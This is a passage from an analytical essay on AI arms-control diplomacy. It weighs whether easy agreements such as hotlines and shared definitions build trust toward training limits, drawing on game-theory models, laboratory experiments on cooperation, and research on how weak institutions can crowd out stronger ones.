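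*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) describes this trade-off in a prisoner's dilemma played twice, with the total stakes fixed. Moving some of the stakes from the first round to the second makes early cooperation safer and increases the reward for appearing cooperative. More players then cooperate in the first round, but their cooperation predicts less well what they will do in the second, where cheating is also more tempting. Players earned the most when roughly a third of the stakes were in the first round.

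Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models a longer relationship, in which two partners jointly set the stakes and then decide over time whether to cooperate or betray each other. According to Hua and Watson's *Starting Small in Project Choice* (2022), that article and a second one from 2002 show that trustworthy partners who start small can always reach lasting cooperation, even when each thinks the other is probably untrustworthy. Small stakes limit the damage from the betrayals that reveal which partners are untrustworthy.

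The stakes have to rise for the partners to reach the agreement they care about. But if the stakes rise quickly, an untrustworthy partner will wait to betray until there is more to take. Hua and Watson's model, in which betrayal ends the relationship, can be used to estimate roughly how quickly is too quickly. Suppose each unit of stakes yields 1 for every year of cooperation and 10 for a betrayal, and each year counts for 80% of the one before. At stakes *s*, betraying now yields 10*s*. Cooperating this year and betraying the next yields *s* plus, after discounting, eight times next year's stakes. The two are equal if the stakes grow by 12.5% a year, and the betrayer prefers to wait if they grow faster. At 12.5%, the stakes take about 20 years to grow tenfold.

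A state that cares enough about the future is trustworthy because it will prefer steady cooperation to a single betrayal. But a patient state that expects an enormous gain from cheating is the hardest kind to expose. A government that expects the first superintelligent system to give it lasting dominance might be one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state values each year at 95% of the one before and that betrayal yields 40 times as much as a year of cooperation. The stakes can then grow by only 2.6% a year before the state does better by waiting to cheat. The example illustrates a conflict between two premises of the case for easy agreements first. Carry-over through trust requires a sequence slow enough to reveal such a state's motives, but a sequence that slow could easily finish too late.

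Watson's results also lend less support to starting with a glossary or a hotline than the phrase "starting small" suggests. In his models, an untrustworthy partner can already gain by betraying in the first stage, though less than it could later. The equivalent for AI would be a limit that first covered a few declared data centres and later expanded. A partner has little to gain by betraying an agreement on a glossary or a hotline, so keeping one reveals very little about whether it would keep an agreement it was tempted to break.

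Starting small can also be a waste. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compares a game that offers several levels of trust with one that offers only full trust or none. A player who withholds trust gets 24. Full trust pays 56 if the partner honours it and 0 if not, while low trust pays 32 if honoured and 20 if not. In a single round, low trust is worthwhile if the chance that the partner is honest is above 33%, and full trust is worthwhile above 43%. When honesty is unlikely, the low level allows some relationships to begin that otherwise would not. When honesty is fairly likely, players still begin low to protect themselves, and the two sides can earn less in total than if full trust had been the only option. Governments that already trust each other enough to sign a hard agreement should probably negotiate it directly.

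### What carries over without trust

Supporters of easy agreements have a good reply to all this. Such agreements can provide things other than trust, such as information, shared measurements, trained officials and a procedure for later negotiators to copy. Some of these make a hard agreement less dangerous to sign even if nobody's opinion of the rival improves.

In the worked example, the government needs a trust of 0.57 because it would lose 4 if cheated. If better monitoring catches cheating sooner and reduces that loss to 1, signing is worthwhile at any trust above 0.25. The original trust of 0.30 is enough as long as the loss is below about 1.3. Monitoring could therefore achieve what would otherwise take two steps that involve sacrifice, and it doesn't depend on the rival being honest.

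How much of this survives when each side doubts the other's motives depends on who controls it:

- **Information** survives if a state can check it for itself. A count of chips that inspectors have made is useful against a dishonest rival, but an annual letter reporting the number of chips is only as reliable as the government that wrote it. Even a truthful letter goes out of date.
- **Shared measurements** survive well if both sides can repeat them. An agreed method for estimating the computing power used in a training run works on anyone's records, although it cannot reveal a run that a state left out of them. It also tells a potential cheater what inspectors will look for.
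- **Trained officials** keep their technical knowledge whatever they think of their counterparts. Their personal contacts are more fragile, since a suspicious government may replace people it considers too friendly with the other side or stop listening to them.
- **Procedures** survive best, because a message format or an inspection timetable is usable by states that dislike each other. The American and Soviet risk reduction centers, which later carried treaty notifications, are an example.

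A procedure that worked when nobody had much reason to cheat may have gaps that appear only under a harder agreement. Negotiators can reuse the timetable for returning a call, but they will still need to find out whether inspectors can detect a hidden cluster.

### Three early steps on AI

Trustworthy and untrustworthy states alike would adopt and use a common definition of "AI incident", so using it would not build trust. The definition could still save time later by giving treaty drafters wording already tested on real cases, though it would save less if states wanted to renegotiate it once it created obligations.

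An incident call can be much more revealing, depending on what the caller admits. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states both have good reason to report an escaped AI agent that is attacking the other country. Reporting a secret failure that harms nobody abroad is better evidence of trustworthiness, because a government would rather hide it. Suppose 60% of trustworthy states would report such a failure, but only 15% of untrustworthy ones. One call would then raise trust from 0.30 to 0.63, enough to sign the hard agreement. But a government could confess to minor failures to gain trust while hiding serious ones. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the other side usually cannot tell whether there was anything to report.

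How much a state reveals by opening a data centre to inspectors depends heavily on who chooses the site, even though this looks like the most demanding of the three agreements. If the host chooses, a cheater can show a building where nothing improper happens. If 90% of trustworthy states and 80% of untrustworthy ones would open a site on those terms, doing so raises trust only from 0.30 to about 0.33. If inspectors choose at short notice from a list of sites that they can check against chip sales and electricity use, the percentages might be closer to the 90 and 30 of the worked example. Some trustworthy states would still refuse because they feared that inspectors would steal model weights or learn how to sabotage the building. Inspection methods that protect such secrets would make a refusal stronger evidence of untrustworthiness, because trustworthy states would have fewer reasons to refuse.

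A state that plans to break a training limit in three years may have nothing to hide today, so it risks little by allowing a single visit. Monitoring equipment that stays in the building, or a full record of where its chips are, would make the later violation harder. Such a state has more reason to refuse these measures than to refuse a visit, so accepting them is better evidence of what a state intends to do.

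## Experiments on whether cooperation carries over to harder games

If people learn nothing about a partner's motives from seeing them keep an easy agreement, then solving a coordination problem together should not make them more cooperative when they are next tempted to cheat. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by having some people play an easy game before a harder one and others play only the harder one. The results conflict, and seem to depend largely on whether the partners stay the same.

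### From a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma

Camerer and Knez ran the closest test of the argument for negotiating easy agreements first. They paired University of Chicago students anonymously and had them play a "weak-link" game for five rounds. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7. If both picked 7, each earned $1.30, and if both picked 1, each earned $0.70. A player who picked 7 when the partner picked 1 earned $0.10. Neither player could gain by picking a lower number than the partner, so the pair's only problem was coordination.

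The same pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma for five rounds, again choosing numbers from 1 to 7. Each step up now cost the player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. Two players who chose 7 earned $2.10 each, and two who chose 1 earned $1.50 each. A player who chose 1 against a partner's 7 earned $2.70 and left the partner with $0.90. For comparison, other pairs played the prisoner's dilemma twice in a row.

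| Players | Chose 7 in the first round | Chose 7 in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| After the weak-link game | 17 of 24 (71%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Comparison group, first prisoner's dilemma | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Comparison group, second prisoner's dilemma | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

All 24 players in the top row had settled on 7 by the second round of the weak-link game, so selecting pairs that got on well does not explain the result. Much of the cooperation lasted until the final round, when players knew they had no future cooperation to lose.

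Before the prisoner's dilemma began, players guessed what their partners would choose and earned 10 cents if they were right. Of the 24 who had played the weak-link game, 20 expected their partners to choose 7, which meant full cooperation. Only seven of the 20 comparison players expected this before their first prisoner's dilemma, and ten before their second. Playing the weak-link game had therefore made people expect more cooperation from each other. But only 17 of the 24 chose 7 themselves, so at least three players expected full cooperation but did not fully cooperate themselves.

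The weak-link game, the easier of the two, was much harder for larger groups. When 21 students played it in threes, only one of the seven groups settled on 7. Four other groups began as pairs and then admitted a third player, who had seen the pair's record, and all four settled on 7. Of the 15 players from groups that coordinated fully, 11 chose 7 at the start of a three-player prisoner's dilemma, compared with 4 of the 18 from the other groups. Part of that gap may exist because cooperative people are better at both games. The results for the groups that grew suggest that two governments with a working practice could admit a third more easily than three could start together.

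### When the two games look different

Camerer and Knez then changed how the harder game looked. Another 22 Chicago students played the same weak-link game, then a prisoner's dilemma with three choices, labelled 1 to 3, that had the same payoffs as choices 1, 4 and 7 in the longer version. Half of the students chose the most cooperative option in the first round. In the comparison group, 29% did so the first time they played and 42% the second time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez concluded that cooperation carries over mainly between games that look alike, but said they would not "bet heavily" on it.

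They were right to be cautious, because everyone in this comparison group was a student at the California Institute of Technology, so the test compared two universities as well as two kinds of practice. The fall from 71% to 50% among Chicago students is a more direct measure of the effect of relabelling, but with groups of 24 and 22, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Relabelling probably weakened the carry-over, but the experiment does not establish that the carry-over disappeared.

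Camerer and Knez also report an experiment by Ahn, Ostrom and others with similar-looking games. Players who had reached the best outcome in all eight earlier coordination games cooperated 65% of the time in later single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 16% for players who had never reached it. However, a player could reach that outcome only by cooperating, so the more successful players may have been more cooperative to begin with.

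### No carry-over among changing partners

A larger experiment found that success in a coordination game did not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, divided 140 University of Pittsburgh students into groups of ten and randomly paired them within their group in every round. Each player chose X or Y. If both chose X, they earned 20 cents each, and if both chose Y, they earned 10 cents each. A player who chose X when the other chose Y earned nothing.

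The experimenters changed only the payoff for choosing Y against X. At 10 or 15 cents the game was a coordination problem, and at 25 or 30 cents it was a prisoner's dilemma. They switched this payoff after about 30 rounds and switched it back after about 30 more. A die roll after each round decided whether a sequence of play continued, so players couldn't know which round would be last. In theory a group could have kept cooperating even in the prisoner's dilemma, because one act of cheating could spread defection through the group and eventually hurt the cheater.

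| Payoff for Y against X, in cents | Chose X in stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 30, then 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 15, then 25, then 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| 30, then 10, then 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 25, then 15, then 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |

Most players who had cooperated almost perfectly for 30 rounds stopped as soon as the temptation rose to 30 cents. In the first round after the change, 40% of them chose X, compared with 60% of players who started the experiment with the same prisoner's dilemma. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the earlier cooperation helped.

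The bottom half of the table is more encouraging for negotiating limits first. Most groups that had failed almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma later coordinated well. The exception was one group of ten, in which cooperation stayed at 9% after the temptation fell from 25 cents to 15. A failed attempt at a hard agreement doesn't necessarily ruin the chances of an easy one, as the six European governments also found after their plan for a common army was defeated.

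The labels cannot explain why Camerer and Knez found a large effect and Duffy and Fehr found none, because Duffy and Fehr used the labels X and Y in both games, although they displayed one game's payoffs in red and the other's in black. The temptation to cheat, relative to the gain from cooperation, was also no larger in Duffy and Fehr's experiment. In Camerer and Knez's game, cheating a fully cooperative partner gained a player 60 cents, the same as each player gained when both moved from full defection to full cooperation. In Duffy and Fehr's, cheating gained 5 or 10 cents, compared with 10 cents from mutual cooperation.

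The most likely explanation is that Camerer and Knez's pairs stayed together. Each player knew how their partner had behaved and could respond if the partner cheated, while Duffy and Fehr's players usually faced someone new. Talks between the United States and China always involve the same two countries, so the fixed pairs are the better comparison.

Duffy and Fehr also review experiments in which practice did carry over. Devetag found that success in one coordination game usually led to success in a different one, and Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta found a similar effect with two other coordination games. Agreeing on a common definition might therefore help governments agree on a test protocol, which is also a coordination problem. Peysakhovich and Rand started with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, designed to make cooperation normal for some players and defection normal for others. Players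 used to cooperation later treated strangers better in single-round games. They had practised cooperating when they could have gained by cheating, which may prepare players better for a hard agreement than a game in which they have no reason to cheat. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of practice directly.

### Raising the stakes within one game

Negotiators could also begin with a small version of the same subject. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested this with 110 University of Wisconsin students. The students played a two-round prisoner's dilemma 20 times, with a new partner each time. In each round, players could take a sum for themselves or give their partner three times as much. The total at stake across the two rounds was always the same, but the computer varied how much of it came in the second round.

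| Share of stakes in round 2 | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 2 | Average points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

A pair could earn from 20 points, if both players always defected, to 60, if both always cooperated. Pairs did best when the stakes started somewhat small, but even then they captured just under a third of the possible gain, and the improvement came from the first round, when less was at risk.

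The results for pairs that started well are more discouraging. In games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. Both cooperated again in only 26 of those games (11%), while one player cheated the other in 79 and both defected in 127. This is a harsh test because the game ended after the second round, so a cheater had no relationship left to lose. A training limit would normally last for years, but a government that expected a lasting advantage from breaking it might treat the decision much like a final round.

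When Andreoni and colleagues let players propose how to divide the stakes between two rounds, many learned to start small. The share of players who on average proposed higher stakes for the second round than the first rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six, and from 45% to 64% in a session of 40 games. Over the last ten of 20 games, pairs earned about 10% more than when the computer set the stakes. When 40% to 60% of the stakes were in the second round, they earned about 19% more than pairs given such a division by the computer.

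Andreoni and colleagues suspect that people learn something about their partner from what the partner proposes. Players were more likely to cooperate after learning that their partner had also proposed a fairly even division. Another possible explanation is that cooperative people prefer such divisions. If Andreoni and colleagues are right, a government that wants to postpone everything of value to the last stage of a negotiation may make its rival more wary.

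Gradual increases worked much better in a game where nobody could gain by cheating. In July 2010, 256 people, most of them students, played in groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each round every player contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each received double the stake, and if anyone held back, the others lost what they had put in. From the seventh round on, the stake was nearly always 14 points, out of an allowance of 20. Groups reached it in one of three ways, with 18 groups on each path:

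| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Groups in which all four contributed in round 7 |
|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 17% |
| 2 throughout, then a jump | 33% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 | 67% |

Groups that failed once rarely recovered. The sudden jump lowered contributions by about 15 percentage points but lowered the share of successful groups by about 40, because one person not contributing was enough to make a group fail. If four players each contribute 92% of the time, independently of one another, the group succeeds 72% of the time. If they each contribute 77% of the time, it succeeds 35% of the time.

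If leaders see a training limit as an assurance problem, like the one in the Beijing experiment, lowering the limit in small steps could help. Andreoni and Samuelson's game is the closer match if leaders see it as a prisoner's dilemma.

### When gradual trust does harm

Kartal and colleagues also worked out when gradual trust beats an all-or-nothing choice in repeated play. Each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. The threshold for full trust is lower than in a single round, where it is 43%, because a player can stop trusting a partner who cheats.

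In the basic version, a player who never trusts gets 24 points a round and can expect 96 in total. A player who always trusts an honest partner gets 56 a round and can expect 224. A player who trusts a dishonest partner gets nothing in the first round and 24 in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so the expected total is 72. If μ is the chance that the partner is honest, full trust is worthwhile when 224μ + 72(1 − μ) is more than 96, or when μ is above about 0.16.

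The model predicts that small steps help below this threshold, unless honesty is so rare that even small steps are not worth the risk. It also predicts that small steps lower the two sides' joint earnings over part of the range above the threshold.

Kartal and colleagues tested this with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. One partner in eight was a computer that always honoured trust, so in the basic version full trust was worthwhile if at least 3.8% of the human partners were honest too. The experimenters then made full trust riskier in several ways. The scores below run from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation in every round).

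| Version | Honest humans needed | Joint score, gradual | Joint score, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal costs more | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Honoured trust pays less | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Honoured trust pays less, and three partners in eight are computers that always cheat | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Gradual trust did harm in the basic version and helped only in the riskiest one. The two middle rows show no statistically significant difference.

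Relations between Washington and Beijing are probably closer to the bottom row than to the top, which favours small steps. But even in the bottom row, small steps achieved only 13% of what full cooperation would have. In the basic version, human partners honoured 59% of low-trust offers in the first round but only 24% of high-trust ones, so good behaviour at low stakes was a poor guide to behaviour at high stakes. Partners also tended to honour full trust more often when it was the only kind available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that people who are tested often may infer that they are not trusted, or may think harder about what they could gain by cheating.

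### From students to governments

It is easier to tell whether practice caused a change in behaviour in a laboratory than in the Cold War record, because an experiment is not interrupted by events like Gorbachev coming to power. But these experiments cover only part of what supporters mean by carry-over. The players gained only experience of each other. They did not develop inspection methods, train officials or set up an office that a later treaty could use. Duffy and Fehr's result is therefore evidence against carry-over through trust, but it provides little evidence about carry-over through shared tools and procedures. The experimenters also told players after each round what they needed to know about the others' choices, which is the hardest thing for treaty inspectors to find out.

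Other differences could make governments either more or less cooperative than students. Unlike governments, the players were anonymous and could not talk, and Camerer and Knez note that discussing a game and making promises is among the things that raise cooperation most. But some students cooperate out of decency when only a few dollars are at stake. In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, between 10% and 13% did so when only one round had any money at stake. A defence ministry may be less willing to do so when a decisive military lead is at stake. Camerer and Knez's players also learned about the harder game only after finishing the easy one, so they could not cooperate at first just to set up a later betrayal. Governments discussing an AI hotline could, because they already know that training limits may come next.

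Each student also decides alone, while the people who decide for a government change. After twelve rounds in Beijing, the experimenters mixed all the players into new groups. In the first round after the mixing, 86% of those whose stakes had risen gradually contributed, compared with 74% of the others, but the difference had disappeared by the next round. If trust between states depends on particular leaders or officials, an election or a purge could undo it about as quickly.

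If Camerer and Knez's relabelling result holds for governments, a sequence that begins with a glossary or a hotline and ends with a cap on training is less likely to work, because these agreements look almost nothing alike. An agreement to declare large training runs would be more similar to a cap. It could use the same unit of computing power, forms and officials as the later cap, so that the cap changed only what a state was allowed to do.

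However, similarity between two agreements probably would not be enough for cooperation to carry over from one to the other. Duffy and Fehr's two games differed in a single payoff, and when it rose, most players changed their behaviour in the first round. A government with analysts to work out what it could gain by cheating is even less likely than those players to overlook the difference between reporting a training run and giving one up.

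## How an easy agreement can crowd out a hard one

An easy agreement crowds out a hard one if it makes the hard one less likely than it would otherwise have been. This does more damage than a failure of cooperation to carry over from the easy subject to the hard one, which leaves governments no worse placed to negotiate the hard one than before. Nobody can observe crowding out directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the easy agreement.

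Critics often cite issues on which states have a weak agreement and no strong one as evidence of crowding out. But the same pattern can arise without it, because governments that cannot agree on limits tend to sign something easier instead, whether or not the easier agreement has any effect. If Washington and Beijing had no prospect of agreeing on a training limit, for example, a hotline agreement could not have prevented one.

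The risk of signing an easy agreement first therefore depends heavily on how likely the hard one already is. Suppose a training limit would be worth 100 units and a hotline 3. Signing the hotline agreement is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a limit by more than three percentage points. That cannot happen if the chance is only 2% to begin with, but it easily could if the chance is 40%. The risk is greatest when a hard agreement has just become achievable, and smallest when political deadlock makes one unlikely.

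### Relief of pressure

A visible agreement may persuade voters or officials that governments have the problem under control. The best evidence comes from climate policy within one country. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) say they had heard people propose small behavioural measures as substitutes for stronger policies, but could find no test of whether the small measures displace the stronger ones. They ran six experiments to test this.

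Participants imagined they were policymakers. The hard policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The easy one was a "nudge", a rule that electricity companies enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. In some experiments, one group could adopt only the tax, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies and could adopt both, but the experimenters varied which came first.

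| Participants | Supported the tax when it was the only option or came first | Supported the tax when the nudge was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| First online sample | 70% | 55% |
| Second sample, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Second sample, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Third sample, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Third sample, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
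| Fourth sample, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| Last online sample, order varied | 70% | 60% |

The falls in the second and last samples were not statistically significant on their own, but the effect was clear when the researchers pooled the climate results. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise did little to prevent the effect among the public policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

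In the fourth sample, which bears most directly on sequencing, a majority supported the tax when they considered it first, but only a minority did when they considered the nudge first. Support for the nudge stayed at about 86% when people considered the tax first. A third group learned about both policies before deciding on either, and only 45% of them supported the tax. If diplomats and voters react the same way, negotiating a hotline and a training limit in parallel would not avoid the problem.

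Giving participants more information prevented this crowding out. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would do little because most emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, compared with 60% among those who considered the nudge first without this information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

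The participants made hypothetical choices in short surveys, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. They also didn't have to bargain with a rival, whereas a government can want a training limit badly and still fail to get one. Still, the experiments show that an easy measure can weaken demand for a hard one without anyone intending it.

### Empty institutions

Some governments want an easy agreement because it relieves the pressure to reach a harder one. *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (Dimitrov, 2019) describes international bodies whose founders deliberately denied them any capacity to make or carry out policy. Dimitrov took part in 21 rounds of negotiations over ten years and interviewed diplomats and observers. His examples are the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

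In The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov describes how the forests forum was created. Canada and the European Union spent the 1990s seeking a binding treaty to protect forests, against a coalition led by the United States and Brazil. After ten years without a result, the American delegation gave a speech about the value of forests and proposed a permanent organisation for non-binding discussions. Everyone else at first opposed the idea because they expected the discussions to produce nothing. They eventually accepted it, then went through the mandate word by word to make sure the forum could not formulate, implement or fund forest policy.

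In Dimitrov's view, such a body does more harm than an open failure. If the talks had collapsed, the public would have known, and campaigners would have kept pressing for a treaty. Once the forum existed, governments could reply that they had already set something up.

Dimitrov's evidence about the forum's design is strong, since he watched the delegates remove its powers. His evidence that the forum prevented a treaty is weaker. The United States and Brazil had blocked one for a decade before the forum existed, and would presumably have continued to do so. The forum may have crowded out a second attempt, perhaps under different governments. There was still no binding treaty on deforestation when Dimitrov spoke in 2021, but we would also expect that if a second attempt had no chance anyway.

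The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 suggests that a weak agreement can instead contribute to a more substantial one. Dimitrov calls the Accord empty, but Aykut, Morena and Foyer (2020) observe in *'Incantatory' governance* that governments took most of the Paris Agreement's headline figures from the Accord six years later. Dimitrov doesn't regard the Paris Agreement as clearly empty, because many governments seriously wanted strong policy, but he thinks others can use it as an excuse for doing little.

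The founders of an AI hotline would promise only that it carries messages, so it would not be an empty institution. A world council on AI safety would come much closer to being one if it had no power to set rules, inspect laboratories or fund research. Its name would suggest that governments were controlling the danger, but its mandate would not allow them to do so through the council.

### Lost linkage

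Crowding out can also happen when everybody is sincere. Suppose that state A wants training limits and state B wants A to accept its technical standards, which would open A's market to B's companies. The payoffs, relative to no agreement, are these:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | +5 | −1 |
| Standards pact | +1 | +4 |
| Both together | +6 | +3 |

Both states gain from a package that combines the standards pact with the limits. If they sign the standards pact first, however, B already has its 4 and will refuse limits that would leave it worse off by 1. A then gets 1 instead of 6, B gets 4 instead of 3, and the combined gain falls from 9 to 5. B therefore has a selfish reason to recommend starting with the easy subject, and can present this as a way to build trust.

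A could refuse to sign the standards pact except as part of the package. If holding out produces the package with probability q and nothing otherwise, A does better to hold out when 6q is more than 1, which means q is above about 17%. Accepting the package is worth 3 to B. Refusing it is worth 4 if A gives in and signs only the pact, and nothing if A walks away. B should therefore accept the package if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that A will walk away.

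Once B has refused, the standards pact is still worth 1 to A, so A is tempted to sign it anyway. B will take the threat more seriously if A's legislature has said it will ratify only the package, or if A can get most of the benefit by agreeing on standards with its allies. A reputation for giving in would also hurt a state that bargains with many others. The threat is hardest to believe when the easy agreement also protects A. Few leaders, for example, would go without a working crisis line for years to extract a concession on training.

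Signing the standards separately loses A the limits only if B's loss from the limits is between 0 and 4. If B would lose more than 4, the package would leave it worse off than no agreement, so A loses nothing by settling the standards early. Hoffmann would expect B's loss to be this large when the limits affect a vital interest, such as a lead in AI. If B gains from the limits, it will sign them anyway. Even when B's loss is between 0 and 4, A may have other things to offer. In the example, any concession that gains B more than 1 and loses A less than 5 would be enough, such as relaxing export controls on chips.

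Linkage can also help with enforcement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) shows that a punishment must take away at least as much as the cheater gained. In the package, A could suspend the standards pact if B broke the limits, so B would lose 4 to gain 1. A could make the same threat if the two agreements were separate, but B could then accuse it of breaking an unrelated promise. The threat also works only for benefits that A can take back. A can stop recognising B's test certificates, but it cannot withdraw a published definition of "AI incident". States therefore lose little leverage by agreeing on a glossary early.

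### Shallow success

Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from an easy agreement that works well. Downs and colleagues were responding to what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states generally keep their international agreements with hardly any enforcement. These scholars concluded that most breaches come from unclear texts, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than punishment.

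Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member compares concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, with those in a district that has not. Both districts' orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may mean only that they have avoided treaties that would require them to change their behavior much.

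An average compliance rate can hide the difference between shallow and deep agreements. If states kept 90 shallow agreements 98% of the time and ten deep ones 60% of the time, the overall rate would be 94%, which is a poor guide to how a new deep agreement would fare.

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show how quickly the need for enforcement grows. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value each period at 95% of the one before. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

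Downs and colleagues find the same shallowness in much of Cold War arms control. The first SALT agreement on missiles froze land-based launchers at existing levels and allowed more missiles on submarines. The second cut the number of launchers but allowed each side's total nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70% by 1985. The parties to the interwar Washington Naval Treaty, which Downs and colleagues consider the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, accepted real constraints and broke them repeatedly. The INF, CFE and strategic arms reduction treaties are harder for the argument to explain, since they required deep cuts and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without these treaties, because its political system was disappearing.

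None of this shows that shallow agreements prevent deep ones. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may well begin with agreements that need little enforcement. But officials could draw the wrong lesson from an easy agreement's success. After ten years in which both governments answered every test call, an official could argue that a training limit needs no inspectors, which would lead to a limit that fails. An official could also argue that relations are already good enough without a limit, in which case there would be no limit at all.

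Trade agreements show that a system can deepen if its enforcement gets stronger too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. Nearly half a century after that agreement began, governments cut trade barriers further, created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and made rulings take effect unless every member objected.

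### Soft law in place of hard law

Lawyers discuss part of this problem as a choice between hard and soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, call an agreement hard if it is legally binding, states precise duties and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply them. It becomes softer as it loses any of these features. Soft law need not be easy, and a binding treaty can require nothing new of the states that join it. The Stockholm Document of 1986, for example, was not a treaty, yet it obliged the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors.

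Soft law has advantages as a permanent substitute for a treaty. Governments can negotiate it with less effort, revise it as they learn and avoid a long fight over ratification. Some scholars add that states promise more when they don't fear being taken to court. Developers will have to keep changing shared AI tests, so a treaty could easily be worse for them than a technical document.

The case for a binding agreement is stronger for a training limit. Shaffer and Pollack report that states tend to choose hard law when cooperation is very valuable and cheating would be tempting and would harm other states. A legal duty makes a promise more credible because breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation and may trigger penalties. There is also little evidence on how much ambitious promises achieve without legal duties. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and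 Oppenheimer (2025) note that few studies have tested the effect of aspirational goals in environmental agreements, although many scholars claim that such goals influence policy on human rights and development.

Most writers on the subject treat soft law as a step towards hard law or as a way to fill in its details. Shaffer and Pollack add that states also use soft law to weaken hard law they dislike. Their 2011 paper describes two examples from security: the legality of nuclear weapons and armed intervention to protect civilians. In both, states and campaigners used non-binding statements to challenge long-standing legal rules, which created confusion about what the rules were.

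This is only indirect evidence of crowding out, because the hard rules in these disputes already existed. It would be more relevant if some states agreed on AI limits and others then promoted a looser code that companies could cite instead. Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other when powerful states want roughly the same thing, and to clash when they disagree about who should bear the costs. On this view, non-binding principles would lead to limits if Washington and Beijing both wanted limits, but the two governments would use the principles against each other if they did not.

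States' disagreement over a hard agreement could spoil the easy one too. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law loses its flexibility when states link it to binding rules elsewhere, because governments then bargain over its wording. WTO rules already tie international standards to binding trade obligations, so an AI testing standard that started as a technical exercise could become a dispute over market access.

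### Occupied ground

A forum that deals with an issue, even weakly, gives governments a reason not to create another. Its staff have jobs and budgets to protect, and its members may prefer a place where they have influence. When someone proposes talks on limits, the staff and members can say that the forum already covers the subject. An annual AI summit could have the same effect as a formal organisation.

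The forum's rules then matter more than its founders may have intended. UN climate talks work by consensus, which Dimitrov says gives each of more than 190 countries a veto. If each of 193 states has only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that none objects is about 14%, compared with 98% for two states. A universal forum is a sensible place to agree on vocabulary, but states might never agree on a training limit there.

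Dimitrov gives an example from Valencia in 2007, where governments were approving the text of a scientific report on climate change. Scientists had prepared the first global map of how warming would affect water supplies. Saudi Arabia objected to the map's forecast for the Saudi region. Delegates argued about the map for a day and a half and then left it out. Consensus is sometimes less strict. In 2010 other governments adopted a set of climate decisions over Bolivia's objection.

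States can often close an existing forum or bypass it. NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened the CFE negotiations a month after closing their unsuccessful talks on troop reductions. Shaffer and Pollack observe that states regularly take an issue to whichever forum suits them best. Two governments that want a training limit could negotiate it bilaterally, whatever a UN body says about its mandate. An existing forum is more of an obstacle to smaller states and campaigners, who cannot easily start a rival one.

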